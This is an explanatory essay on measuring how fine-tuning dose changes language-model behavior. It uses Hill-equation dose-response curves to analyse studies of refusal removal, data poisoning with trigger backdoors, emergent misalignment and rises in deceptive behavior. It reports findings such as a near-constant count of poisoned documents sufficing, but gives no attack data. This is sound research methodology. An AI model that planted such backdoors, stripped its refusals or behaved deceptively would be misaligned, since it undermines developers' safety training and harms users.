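# How few fine-tuning examples change a language model's behavior: dose-response curves

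## Fine-tuning and the parts of a dose-response curve

Fine-tuning is further training of a machine-learning model that has already gone through a long first round of training. A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its first round of training uses trillions of tokens to set billions of numerical weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights using far less data. AI companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to make the assistant decline dangerous requests. Other people can use it to remove those refusals, sometimes with as few as ten examples.

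Pharmacologists give several doses of a drug, measure the effect of each, and draw a dose-response curve through the results. Researchers can do the same with fine-tuning. The dose is the amount of fine-tuning, such as the number of distinct training examples, and the response is the change in measured behavior, such as the rise in the share of harmful requests that the model fulfills. A result such as "ten examples removed the refusals" is one point on a curve, which isn't enough to show where the curve begins to rise, how steeply it climbs, or where it levels off.

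### What happens during fine-tuning

The simplest kind is supervised fine-tuning. Someone collects prompts and the answers they want, and an algorithm changes the weights so that the model gives those answers a higher probability. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal as minimizing the average of −log π(y | x), where x is the prompt, y the demonstrated answer, and π(y | x) the probability the model assigns to that answer. If that probability is already close to 1, the example contributes almost nothing to the average and barely changes the weights. An improbable answer changes them much more. Ten answers the model would hardly ever have produced therefore have a larger effect than ten it would have given anyway.

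In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of learning from demonstrated ones. A person or a program scores the model's answers, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. Jiang and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning as the special case of reinforcement learning in which only an exact match with the demonstration earns any reward.

One example is not the same dose in reinforcement learning as in training on demonstrations, because the two methods deliver very different amounts of information. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, says that a demonstration can supply information in proportion to its length, while a scored answer supplies roughly one bit. With answers thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning takes in about a thousand times less information per token. One of the company's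 runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, for a total of 320,000 bits at most.

Training proceeds in steps. At each step, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights to improve the model's results on that batch. One pass through the whole data set is an epoch. Training on a hundred examples in batches of ten for three epochs takes thirty steps and uses each example three times. A much larger run, the reinforcement learning of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in all.

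Retraining every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then computes with

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where γ is a fixed scaling constant. The width of the thin matrices is the rank, and it sets how many numbers there are to train. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has nearly 17 million entries; a rank-1 addition to it has 8,192. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported 10,000 times fewer trained parameters for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion.

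Thinking Machines varied LoRA's rank from 1 to 512 and found that, on small and medium-sized data sets, LoRA learned as efficiently as full fine-tuning and reached the same result. It fell behind when the data exceeded what the added weights could hold. In some settings, large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, even on a set of 10,000 examples and regardless of rank. LoRA did worse, too, when the weights were added only to the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another. The supervised experiments measured prediction error, not harmful behavior, so the result may not carry over. But it gives no reason to think that a well-configured LoRA run on a tiny data set has a weaker effect merely because it trains few weights.

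*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the recipe of the open OLMo 3 models. The model trains on 2.1 million supervised examples, then on 150,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, from which it learns to prefer the better one. Ten examples would be one part in 210,000 of the supervised portion.

### How a model comes to refuse

A model that has only been pretrained does not consistently refuse dangerous prompts. Developers teach it to refuse during fine-tuning, most simply by adding dangerous prompts paired with polite refusals to the ordinary training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the data, and this dose was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

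Preference pairs can serve the same purpose. For harmful prompts, the training data for Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) pairs a preferred safe answer with a rejected unsafe one. The rejected answers also include needless refusals, because a model that has learned only to refuse will refuse harmless questions too.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's two-stage procedure. In the supervised stage, engineers give a reasoning model a prompt and the written safety policy, then record its reasoning and answer. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The engineers train on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the prompt, so that the trained model reasons from the policy without seeing it. In the reinforcement-learning stage, automatic graders score each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward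 is the product of the two scores. A plainly unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a curt refusal gets little. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned either to comply or to refuse, but GPT-5, which was trained with the product reward, can also give a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail.

Models that refuse equally often may rely on different internal computations to do so. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models of eight or nine billion parameters to refuse, using three methods, and found that the method changed the internal computation behind the refusal. No method achieved all three of their goals, which were refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behavior that small edits can correct. The same dose of later fine-tuning could plausibly have different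 effects on two models that start with identical refusal rates.

### The Hill equation

The usual formula for a dose-response curve goes back to the physiologist Archibald Hill, who published it in 1910 to describe how hemoglobin takes up oxygen. With a term for the starting level it reads

$$E = E_0 + (E_{max} - E_0)\,\frac{D^h}{ED_{50}^h + D^h}$$

D is the dose, and E is the score after that dose, such as the percentage of harmful test requests that the model fulfills. E0 is the score before any fine-tuning, and Emax is the score that the curve approaches as the dose grows very large. ED50, the half-effect dose, is the dose at which the score is midway between E0 and Emax, because the fraction in the formula equals one half when D = ED50. The exponent h, the Hill coefficient, sets how steep the curve is. *Targeted randomization dose optimization trials enable fractional dosing of scarce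 drugs* uses the same four parameters. Its outcome is the probability that a patient responds, and a refusal test also measures a probability.

With the invented values E0 = 2%, Emax = 90%, ED50 = 5 examples and h = 1.5, a dose of 10 examples gives a fraction of 10^1.5 / (10^1.5 + 5^1.5) = 31.6 / 42.8, or 0.74. The model therefore rises by 74% of the possible 88 points, from 2% to 67%. The table gives the same calculation for other doses and for two other invented data sets.

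| Curve (E0 = 2%, h = 1.5 throughout) | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED50 = 5, Emax = 90% | 9% | 46% | 67% | 87% | 89% |
| ED50 = 1, Emax = 90% | 46% | 83% | 87% | 90% | 90% |
| ED50 = 1, Emax = 50% | 26% | 46% | 49% | 50% | 50% |

A data set is more potent when its half-effect dose (ED50) is smaller. The ceiling is the largest response that any dose of a given kind produces, which is 88 points where Emax is 90% and 48 points where it is 50%. People often confuse the two. A data set with an ED50 of 1 and an Emax of 50% is five times as potent as one with an ED50 of 5 and an Emax of 90%, but which is stronger depends on the dose. The more potent data set has a larger effect at one example (26% against 9%), the same effect at five, and a much smaller effect at a hundred (50% against 89%).

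*Cheburator Software for Automatically Calculating Drug Inhibitory Concentrations* distinguishes a relative half-effect dose, which produces half of the particular drug's maximum effect, from an absolute one, which produces 50% of the full scale. The Hill equation uses the relative dose. In the worked example, the relative dose is 5 examples and the absolute dose is about 5.6. If Emax were 40%, the relative dose would still be 5, but the absolute dose would not exist because no dose would bring the score to 50%.

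*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) applies the absolute version to language models, though its dose was text injected into a running model, not fine-tuning. Kaplanski fed a model's output back to it for thirty rounds, inserted text partway, and checked whether the run ended differently from a matched undisturbed run. The rate of different endings crossed 50% at about 40 tokens and levelled off near 67%. But two undisturbed runs ended differently about 35% of the time because of random sampling, so the largest effect above that baseline was about 32 points. The equation should include E0 because a half-effect dose of 40 tokens, reported alone, could suggest that the rate rose from zero to 100%.

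When the curve is plotted against the logarithm of the dose, its slope at the midpoint increases with h (*An unbiased metric of antiproliferative drug effect in vitro*, 2016). In the worked example, that slope is 88 × 1.5 × ln(10) / 4, or about 76 points per tenfold increase in dose. Nine tenths of the rise is complete at about 22 examples. Beyond that, the curve is in saturation, where further training adds almost nothing.

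Some writers describe a threshold at the low end of the curve, a dose below which nothing happens. *Dynamical modeling of drug effect using hybrid systems* includes a "minimum effective dose" below which the drug has no effect. The Hill equation has no threshold, since every dose above zero produces some response, but from the data alone a steep Hill curve can look the same as a true threshold. When h is raised from 1.5 to 4 in the worked example, one fine-tuning example moves the score from 2% to 2.1%, which no test of ordinary size would detect, while ten examples raise it to 85%.

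A model's behavior doesn't have to follow the equation, which can only rise toward its ceiling or fall toward its floor. On one of Kaplanski's stricter measures, the rate fell from 51% at 1,500 tokens to 32% at 2,000, then rose to 41% at 3,000, though most of that dip disappeared when the runs continued for another fifty rounds. In Thinking Machines' experiments, prediction error fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps until the smaller LoRA adapters ran out of capacity.

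### When every dose is too large

Suppose a study tests the two earlier curves with an Emax of 90% at only 50 and 100 examples. The scores are 87.3% and 89.0% if the half-effect dose is 5, and 89.8% and 89.9% if it is 1. The fivefold difference in potency changes the score by only 2.4 points at 50 examples and 0.9 points at 100. On a test of 100 requests, a rate near 88% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the results would not distinguish the two curves. At a single example, the scores would have been 9% for a half-effect dose of 5 and 46% for a half-effect dose of 1.

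Statisticians call a value censored when they know only that it lies beyond some limit. The half-effect dose in the study with 50 and 100 examples is censored. It must be below 50, assuming only that the response rises with dose, because the score of 87% after 50 examples is more than halfway from 2% to even the highest possible ceiling, 100%. The results don't determine whether the half-effect dose is 30, 3 or less than 1.

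Fitting a curve does not solve the problem, because different combinations of ED50 and steepness (h) can fit the same score. A score of 87.3% at 50 examples fits an ED50 of 5 with h = 1.5, an ED50 of 1.6 with h = 1, or an ED50 of 16 with h = 3. At 100 examples those three curves still differ by only about one point, at 89.0%, 88.6% and 89.7%. Software will still return an ED50, but it will depend on the steepness the analyst assumed. Pharmacologists have the same problem with small data sets. In *Integrating PBPK Simulation and In Vitro Pharmacodynamics*, a study of liver stress from an HIV drug, four concentrations were too few to estimate the half-effect value, the ceiling and the steepness together, and the final model uses a half-effect value that was fixed beforehand.

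Drug researchers routinely record censored measurements, which give only a bound on a value. Abou-Abbas, Mhanna and colleagues (2026), in *A curated multi-endpoint drug-protein bioactivity dataset with construct-aware protein targets*, compiled 2,919,717 measurements of how strongly compounds act on proteins. About a fifth are censored, with 201,933 giving an upper limit and 392,160 a lower one. A lower limit arises when even the largest dose produces less than half the effect. Kaplanski's results also include a lower limit. When the loop kept only its most recent text, about 36% of runs left their original pattern for good at the largest dose tested, 400 tokens, so the 50% dose, if there is one, is higher.

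One sensible way to handle a bound is to report no number. *Comparative evaluation of green-synthesized CeO2-rich and multi-rare-earth-containing oxide-rich nanoparticles* excludes every half-effect estimate that falls outside the tested concentrations, and enters "not reached" where the response stays under 50%. Another is to include the bound in the statistics as a bound. *Machine Learning Models to Predict Inhibition of the Bile Salt Export Pump* (2020) does this when every tested concentration already gives more than half the effect. When it averages repeated measurements, it uses the probability density at the measured value for an exact measurement, and the probability of lying anywhere beyond the limit for a censored one.

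A bound can also be enough to answer some questions. Abou-Abbas and colleagues sort compounds at a cutoff of 1,000 nanomolar, so they can classify a compound reported as "below 500" but not one reported as "below 5,000." Similarly, if a half-effect dose is reported as "below 50 examples," we know it is under a hundred but not whether it is under ten.

In most published work on fine-tuning and safety, the smallest dose tested already produces most of the effect, so the results give only an upper bound on the half-effect dose. This makes models hard to compare. If one model's half-effect dose is "at most 10 examples" and another's is "at most 100", the second model may still be the more fragile of the two, if it was never tested with fewer than 100 examples.

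### Where the comparison with drugs is only formal

Training examples are not interchangeable the way milligrams of a pure drug are, so a count of them is an incomplete measure of dose. Jiang and colleagues describe one project that fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and matched the performance of much larger models, and another that selects the most informative examples. Kaplanski found a similar difference with injected text. At large doses, varied passages pushed 74 to 79% of runs permanently out of their original pattern, compared with 54 to 58% for the same amount of repeated text. An ED50 for fine-tuning is therefore specific to the data set, the model and the training settings.

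The order of the examples also matters, but the Hill equation accounts only for dose. Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so training on the same hundred examples in a different order can produce a different model. Some developers make use of this through curriculum learning, in which they choose prompts of intermediate difficulty as training goes on, because the model learns little from prompts that are too easy or too hard.

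The Hill coefficient, h, also loses its original meaning in fine-tuning. For hemoglobin, h is above 1 because one bound oxygen molecule makes it easier for the next to bind. Fine-tuning has no equivalent binding process, so h describes only the shape of the curve. In many drug trials, the curve shows the share of patients who respond at each dose, whereas a fine-tuning curve usually shows a percentage of test prompts for a single model. A gentle slope may therefore mean only that the model stops refusing some requests sooner than others.

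Researchers can test each dose on a fresh copy of the same original model, whereas a pharmacologist cannot return a patient to their state before treatment to try a different dose. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows three lines of post-training that all begin from one base model, OLMo 3 7B. Researchers can also save copies partway through a run and test each one, as in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), so that one run yields many points on the curve. They still need to repeat runs, because runs that differ only in their random starting number can produce different results.

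A run on two examples also takes less computing than a run on a hundred, so censoring in fine-tuning studies comes mostly from the choice of doses rather than from a limit of the method. The exception is a data set so potent that one example already moves the response past halfway. The experimenter can't give less than one example, and so has to measure the dose in some other unit.

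## What counts as the dose and what counts as the response

Studies of fine-tuning usually give the dose as a number of examples. Two runs on ten examples can differ a hundredfold in the amount of training if one uses each example once and the other uses each a hundred times. The examples may also be a line or several pages long, and may make up the whole data set or a tiny part of it. Researchers measure the response in several ways too, from counting refusals to grading how harmful each answer is. Changing the unit of dose or the measure of response can reverse the order of two results.

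### Distinct examples and repeated exposures

An exposure is one use of one example in training, so ten examples over five epochs give fifty exposures. In *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance*, Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues (2024) varied examples and exposures separately to find out how many training sentences a model needs before a language test measures it adequately. They fine-tuned two Japanese models of about seven billion parameters on 1, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 sentences, using each sentence once. Then they repeated the smaller sets until each reached 1,000 exposures, using one sentence 1,000 times, for example, or ten sentences 100 times each.

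Repetition raised scores on a reading-comprehension task even when the model had only one or ten sentences. On a sentence-similarity task, 100 sentences repeated ten times were enough for good accuracy. Going from 1,000 sentences to 10,000 added little on four of the five tasks. The exception was judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and Sakai and colleagues could not explain why that task differed.

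Training used batches of eight sentences, so one sentence used once gives a single update of the weights. One sentence used a thousand times gives 125 updates, the same as a thousand different sentences used once each. In the single-pass runs, smaller sets had both less variety and fewer updates, so a curve drawn from those runs alone would combine the effects of both.

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fixed the total at 51,200 exposures and varied the number of distinct examples. They trained OLMo 3 7B on long worked-out solutions and tested it on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Training on 400 examples for 128 epochs beat a single pass over 51,200 examples by 12 to 26 percentage points, depending on the test. Average accuracy was 17% after one pass over 51,200 examples, 28% after four passes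 over 12,800, and 38% after sixteen passes over 3,200, with almost no gain from further repetition.

Neither the number of distinct examples nor the number of exposures correctly predicts which of these runs had the larger effect. The 400-example run had a larger effect than the single-pass run, with 1/128 as many distinct examples and the same number of exposures. More repetition doesn't always help. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29% after eight passes and fell to 12% at 128. Part of the gain also came from learning to finish answers within the length limit, because unfinished answers count as wrong. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers, against about 89% after 32 epochs. These results are all for reasoning, and refusals may respond to repetition differently.

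The number of distinct examples is the better unit for a reader who wants to know how much data someone has to collect. If the reader wants to know how much training the model received, the number of exposures or weight updates is a closer measure.

Examples also differ in length and content. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) cut two harmless instruction data sets, Alpaca and Dolly, to 14,624 question-answer pairs each. Dolly's pairs are longer, and fine-tuning a model through OpenAI's paid service cost $37.95 on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca. The two runs therefore used quite different numbers of tokens for the same number of examples.

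In another experiment, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with the model's own. The model trained on its own answers was much less harmful than the one trained on the human answers, as one would expect, since the model already assigned those answers a high probability. Yet the two sets of answers are the same dose if dose is measured by the number of examples.

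Some researchers vary the number of trained parameters instead, or estimate the dose in bits of information.

### Absolute count and share of the data

Harmful examples often make up only part of a data set. Deliberately adding them to another developer's training data is called a data-poisoning attack. A common aim is to create a backdoor, which is unwanted behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Before 2025, researchers mostly described such attacks by the poisoned share of the data. If an attack's success depends on that share, an attacker needs more poisoned documents as data sets grow.

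Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this in pretraining. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger, and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models. At every size, 250 documents were enough to teach this behavior, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

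Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of clean data from that of model size. The backdoor again depended on the number of poisoned documents.

The same held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, using data sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For these runs they fitted a formula for the attack success rate, the share of triggered harmful requests that the model fulfills:

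$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the whole data set. As β grows, the exponent shrinks toward zero and the success rate approaches 86%. The success rate reaches half that ceiling at about 15 poisoned examples (1.5% of the data) when n is 1,000, 17 (0.17%) when n is 10,000, and 19 (0.019%) when n is 100,000. A hundredfold increase in the data therefore raises this half-effect dose only from about 15 to 19 when it is measured as a count, but lowers it about eightyfold when it is measured as a share.

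The formula is reliable for this weak dependence on n, but less reliable for exact doses. One run with 100 poisoned examples in 1,000 reached 96%, above the supposed ceiling. For a harmless backdoor that makes GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German, a similar formula predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 examples, but the runs needed between 50 and 90.

Souly and colleagues found that some other factors had larger effects than the amount of clean data. In the German experiment, reducing the learning rate (the size of each weight update) sixteenfold raised the number of examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The same number of poisoned examples had different effects when bunched at the start or end of a run than when spread at random. The model also needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive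 updates on poisoned data, which would make weight updates part of the dose too. The number of examples reported in a study therefore applies to that study's settings.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples for five epochs. The harmful share was 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2%, which is 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 examples. The total never changed, so the count and share of harmful examples rose together, and the results can't show which of them matters.

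Larger models generally learned more of the unwanted behavior from the same data. The trend was statistically significant after five epochs for answering harmful requests and for political bias, but not for a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code. In Google's Gemma 2 series, larger models probably learned less. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually vulnerable for its size, so the reversal may be due more to that model than to any special robustness in the larger ones.

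Souly and colleagues needed the same number of poisoned documents at every model size, while Bowen and colleagues found larger models more susceptible. These findings may be compatible, because the larger models in the pretraining experiments also had more clean data. Souly and colleagues suggest that if a larger model learns more from each poisoned example and extra clean data slightly weakens the effect, the two influences could roughly cancel.

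The pretraining doses were also too far apart to exclude a modest effect of model size. If 100 documents fail and 250 succeed, the dose needed lies between them and could differ by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest model and the largest. The backdoor developed similarly during training across model sizes, which is evidence against a difference that large but not against a smaller one.

Bowen and colleagues instead measured the average rise in score over four fixed doses. A larger rise could mean a smaller half-effect dose or a higher ceiling, so their result does not show that larger models need fewer examples to reach half of their own maximum.

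*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) is another, weaker test of whether the number of harmful examples matters or their share of the data. Saxena trained three models on bad medical advice that always came with a formatting instruction in the prompt. When that instruction was present, the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 12.2 to 22.8% of the time after training on the bad advice alone, and 11.8 to 21.8% of the time when the training data also included all the available good advice. But there were 1,247 bad examples and only 423 good ones, so the harmful share fell only from 100% to about 75%. The fine-tuning runs on Llama are a much better test because they cover a hundredfold range of data.

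The table compares four runs from these studies.

| Run | Distinct harmful examples | Exposures to them | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena, bad advice only, one epoch | 1,247 | 1,247 | 100% |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 250 | 0.00016% of tokens |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning, 1,000 examples in all | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| Bowen and colleagues, highest share | 100 | 500 | 2% |

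The pretraining run's dose was two and a half times Bowen and colleagues' dose when measured in distinct examples, half of it when measured in exposures, and less than a ten-thousandth of it when measured as a share of the training data. Of the two runs with 100 examples, one had five times as many exposures as the other, but its examples made up a fifth as large a share of the training data.

### One prompt in reinforcement learning

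When researchers report that reinforcement learning on one prompt removed a model's refusals, that prompt is not comparable to one supervised example, because the model trains on many scored answers to it. For example, a hypothetical but ordinary run of 100 steps with 16 answers per step would train the model on 1,600 answers.

Repeating one supervised example 1,600 times gives the model the same answer each time, whereas a reinforcement learning run on one prompt can produce 1,600 different answers, and the grader's scores add information that isn't in the prompt. Thinking Machines estimates that each scored answer provides roughly one bit, so the run could provide up to about 1,600 bits. Its dose would be 1 if measured in distinct prompts, 100 in weight updates, and 1,600 in scored answers.

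Scored answers are the closest equivalent to exposures, but even they can overstate the dose. Many algorithms compare the scores of answers to the same prompt. If all 16 answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from the comparison about which is better.

### Refusals, grades and judgments

The simplest measure of the response is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfills. Fraser and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, and had a second language model label whether each answer fulfilled the request. This label doesn't measure how harmful the answer is. When two fine-tuned models answered the same request for insults, the labeling model marked both answers as fulfilling it, but a toxicity detector scored one at 0.04 and the other at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. As fine-tuning went on, one model fulfilled more requests for hate speech,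 but its answers didn't become much more toxic on average.

StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, grades the content as well. Bowen and colleagues had the model answer 50 harmful requests and used another model to score each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether it avoids refusing and how specific and convincing it is. They then subtracted the model's average score before fine-tuning from its average score afterward. Souly and colleagues used a yes-or-no version of the same grading instructions, so their result is a percentage of answers rather than an average score.

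Studies of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples leads to bad behavior elsewhere, usually have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual rule, which counts an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. The coherence cutoff keeps nonsense from counting as misalignment, but it also changes which answers enter the calculation. In the paper's experiments with eight models and thirteen data sets, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that were coherent fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points, so its misalignment rate after fine-tuning was based on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of answers.

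Domingues and colleagues count refusals in the denominator when refusing is the right response, as with requests for dangerous content. They exclude refusals for behaviors such as false statements, because a refusal contains no answer for the judge to compare with the correct one.

The same model after the same dose can get different scores depending on how the response is measured. Suppose a model is given 100 harmful requests. It refuses 40, writes nonsense for 10, gives 20 vague answers that a grader scores at 0.2, and gives 30 detailed answers that score 0.8. Its fulfillment rate is 60% if everything except a refusal counts. Its average grade is 0.28 if refusals and nonsense score 0. Detailed harmful answers make up 33% of its coherent responses, or 60% if refusals are excluded.

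The measured response also depends on the questions asked. Eight open-ended questions have become a standard test of emergent misalignment, and Domingues and colleagues compared them with their own set of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behavior. Averaged over their models, training on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, although discrimination clearly increased on the larger set. The two tests gave different results for 21% of pairs of training data sets when used to rank which had the stronger effect. A curve can therefore stay flat on the eight questions even when the model's behavior has changed.

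For abilities, researchers often report the fraction of the gap recovered. If a model scores 20% before training, 70% after full training and 60% after a small dose, the small dose recovers 40 of 50 points, or 80% of the gap. This is the same fraction as in the Hill equation, provided that full training reaches the true ceiling. If it falls short of that ceiling, the denominator is too small and the small dose looks more effective than it is.

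### How a cutoff can turn a slope into a jump

A yes-or-no cutoff can hide a gradual change in scores until they cross the cutoff. Suppose a judge scores a model's answers for alignment, and the average score is 80 after one training example and falls by 10 points each time the number of examples doubles. The scores of individual answers follow a bell curve around that average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table shows what a study would report under two cutoffs, and if the scores varied more widely.

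| Training examples | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Answers below 30 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| Answers below 50 | 2% | 50% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers below 30, standard deviation of 20 | 7% | 16% | 31% | 50% | 69% |

The average falls steadily, but almost no answers score below 30 with up to 16 examples, and almost all do with 64. This change is steep because the answers cluster closely around the average, and it doesn't require a sudden change in the model. With a standard deviation of 20, the same averages and cutoff give a gentle slope. A reader who saw only the share of answers below 30 could wrongly conclude that misalignment has a threshold at about 20 examples.

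The half-effect dose also depends on the cutoff. It is 32 examples with a cutoff of 30 and 8 with a cutoff of 50, so two laboratories using these different cutoffs could train the same model on the same data and report potencies that differ by a factor of four. Domingues and colleagues check whether their ranking of models holds under fifteen combinations of cutoffs. This is a sensible test of a ranking, but it would not reveal the discrepancy in potency, because a new cutoff can shift every model's curve without changing the ranking.

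In the pretraining experiments, 100 documents also counted as a failure partly because of a cutoff. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. Perplexity varies continuously, so 100 documents could have had an effect too small to count as a success.

### Correcting for the starting rate

A model that already misbehaves in 60% of its answers can get worse by at most 40 points, while one that starts at 10% can get worse by 90. Domingues and colleagues therefore divide each rise by the room left above the starting rate, a correction called headroom normalization:

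$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Dividing the rise in a behavior's rate by the headroom (100% minus the starting rate) corrects for different starting points. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer now shows the behavior. The correction can reverse a comparison. If one model goes from 10% to 40% and another from 60% to 80%, the first rises more in points (30 against 20), but the second uses up more of its headroom (0.50 against 0.33).

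Deception is the clearest case in their results. Before any fine-tuning, the models behaved deceptively in 46 to 70% of the relevant tests. Gemma 4 31B, one of the most resistant models overall, still had an average normalized shift of 0.425 on deception. That shift would be a rise of 23 percentage points from a starting rate of 46%, but only 13 points from a starting rate of 70%. Domingues and colleagues also publish the starting rates and unadjusted differences, so readers can see how much the correction contributes.

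The formula works less well for improvements. A fall from 60% to 40% gives −0.50, while a fall from 10% to zero, which removes the behavior completely, gives only −0.11. It also assumes that 100% is attainable, but a model that lacks the knowledge to answer some dangerous questions will stay below 1 however long it is trained.

Within one model, headroom normalization doesn't change the half-effect dose, because it subtracts one constant from every point on the curve and divides by another. The dose that gives half of the largest rise in points therefore also gives half of the largest normalized rise. Normalization does change how the ceilings of different models or behaviors compare. Gap recovered sets every ceiling to 100%, so it suits comparisons of potency but doesn't show how much behavior changed in absolute terms.

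### How much scores vary between runs

Repeated runs give different scores even when the dose and the measure are fixed. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on each of their two harmless data sets for five epochs, and repeated every run with five random seeds, the starting numbers that control chance events in training such as the order of the data. All the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests than the originals. The gap between seeds was largest for Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs, which fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another.

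Part of that spread comes from the test, because models usually choose their words partly at random. When Fraser and colleagues tested one fine-tuned model five times, its score varied, generally more than the original model's did. A rate near 78% on 440 independent requests has a standard error of about 2 points, so five measurements would typically span 4 to 5 points by chance. A span of 9 points suggests that the seeds produced models that really differed, but it was the widest span in the study, so it probably overstates the usual variation.

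The invented curve from the previous section has a half-effect dose of 5 examples and a ceiling of 90%. On that curve, a score of 73% corresponds to a dose of 13 examples and a score of 82% to 23. A researcher with one run could therefore be wrong about the effective dose by a factor of almost two. The error is smaller in the steep middle of the curve and larger near the ceiling, where most published doses lie.

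Small changes in setup add to this. For the Llama models, answers generated with more randomness were more harmful on average, but the ranges overlapped so much that comparing one run at each setting could have given the opposite result. For the Mistral models, randomness made no visible difference. Fraser and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that disagreed about whether training beyond one epoch makes a model more harmful. In their own runs, harmfulness rose or stayed level after the first epoch.

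Hidden training settings are another obstacle. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the same data through OpenAI's service, the model became less harmful, probably because OpenAI applies safeguards during or after training. Souly and colleagues needed a larger number of harmful examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo than for Llama and could not determine why, since OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models.

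Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and data set once. Their confidence intervals separate Qwen3-8B, with an average normalized shift of 0.236, from Gemma 3 12B, with 0.220, but the intervals account only for the choice of test items. Averaging over thirteen data sets reduces the effect of the random seed, but may not reduce it enough to make a difference of 0.016 meaningful.

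### What a comparable study should report

Fraser and colleagues recommend changing one variable at a time, repeating measurements, and publishing all the settings for training and for generating answers. Comparing dose-response curves requires somewhat more:

- The number of distinct harmful examples, the size of the whole data set, the number of epochs, and the totals of tokens and weight updates. With these, a reader can convert between count, share and exposures. For reinforcement learning, the study should add the number of scored answers.
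- The score before fine-tuning and the score at every dose, including at least one dose that produces less than half of the largest effect and enough high doses to show where the curve levels off.
- A comparison run on harmless data with the same number of updates. Fraser and colleagues point out that with a fixed batch size and number of epochs, a larger data set also means more updates, so a difference between two data sets may come from the extra training.
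- The test questions, the judge, the cutoffs, and the treatment of refusals and incoherent answers. The average score should appear beside any yes-or-no rate, so that readers can tell a jump in behavior from one that the cutoff produced.
- Several training seeds at each dose, and repeated tests of the same model. If seeds vary as much as in the worst case that Fraser and colleagues found, the standard deviation is about 4 points, and the average of five runs has a standard error of a little under 2.

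None of this requires publishing the harmful examples. Souly and colleagues withheld code and data that might make attacks easier, and Bowen and colleagues kept their fine-tuned models private. Both papers still report enough doses and outcomes for others to compare.

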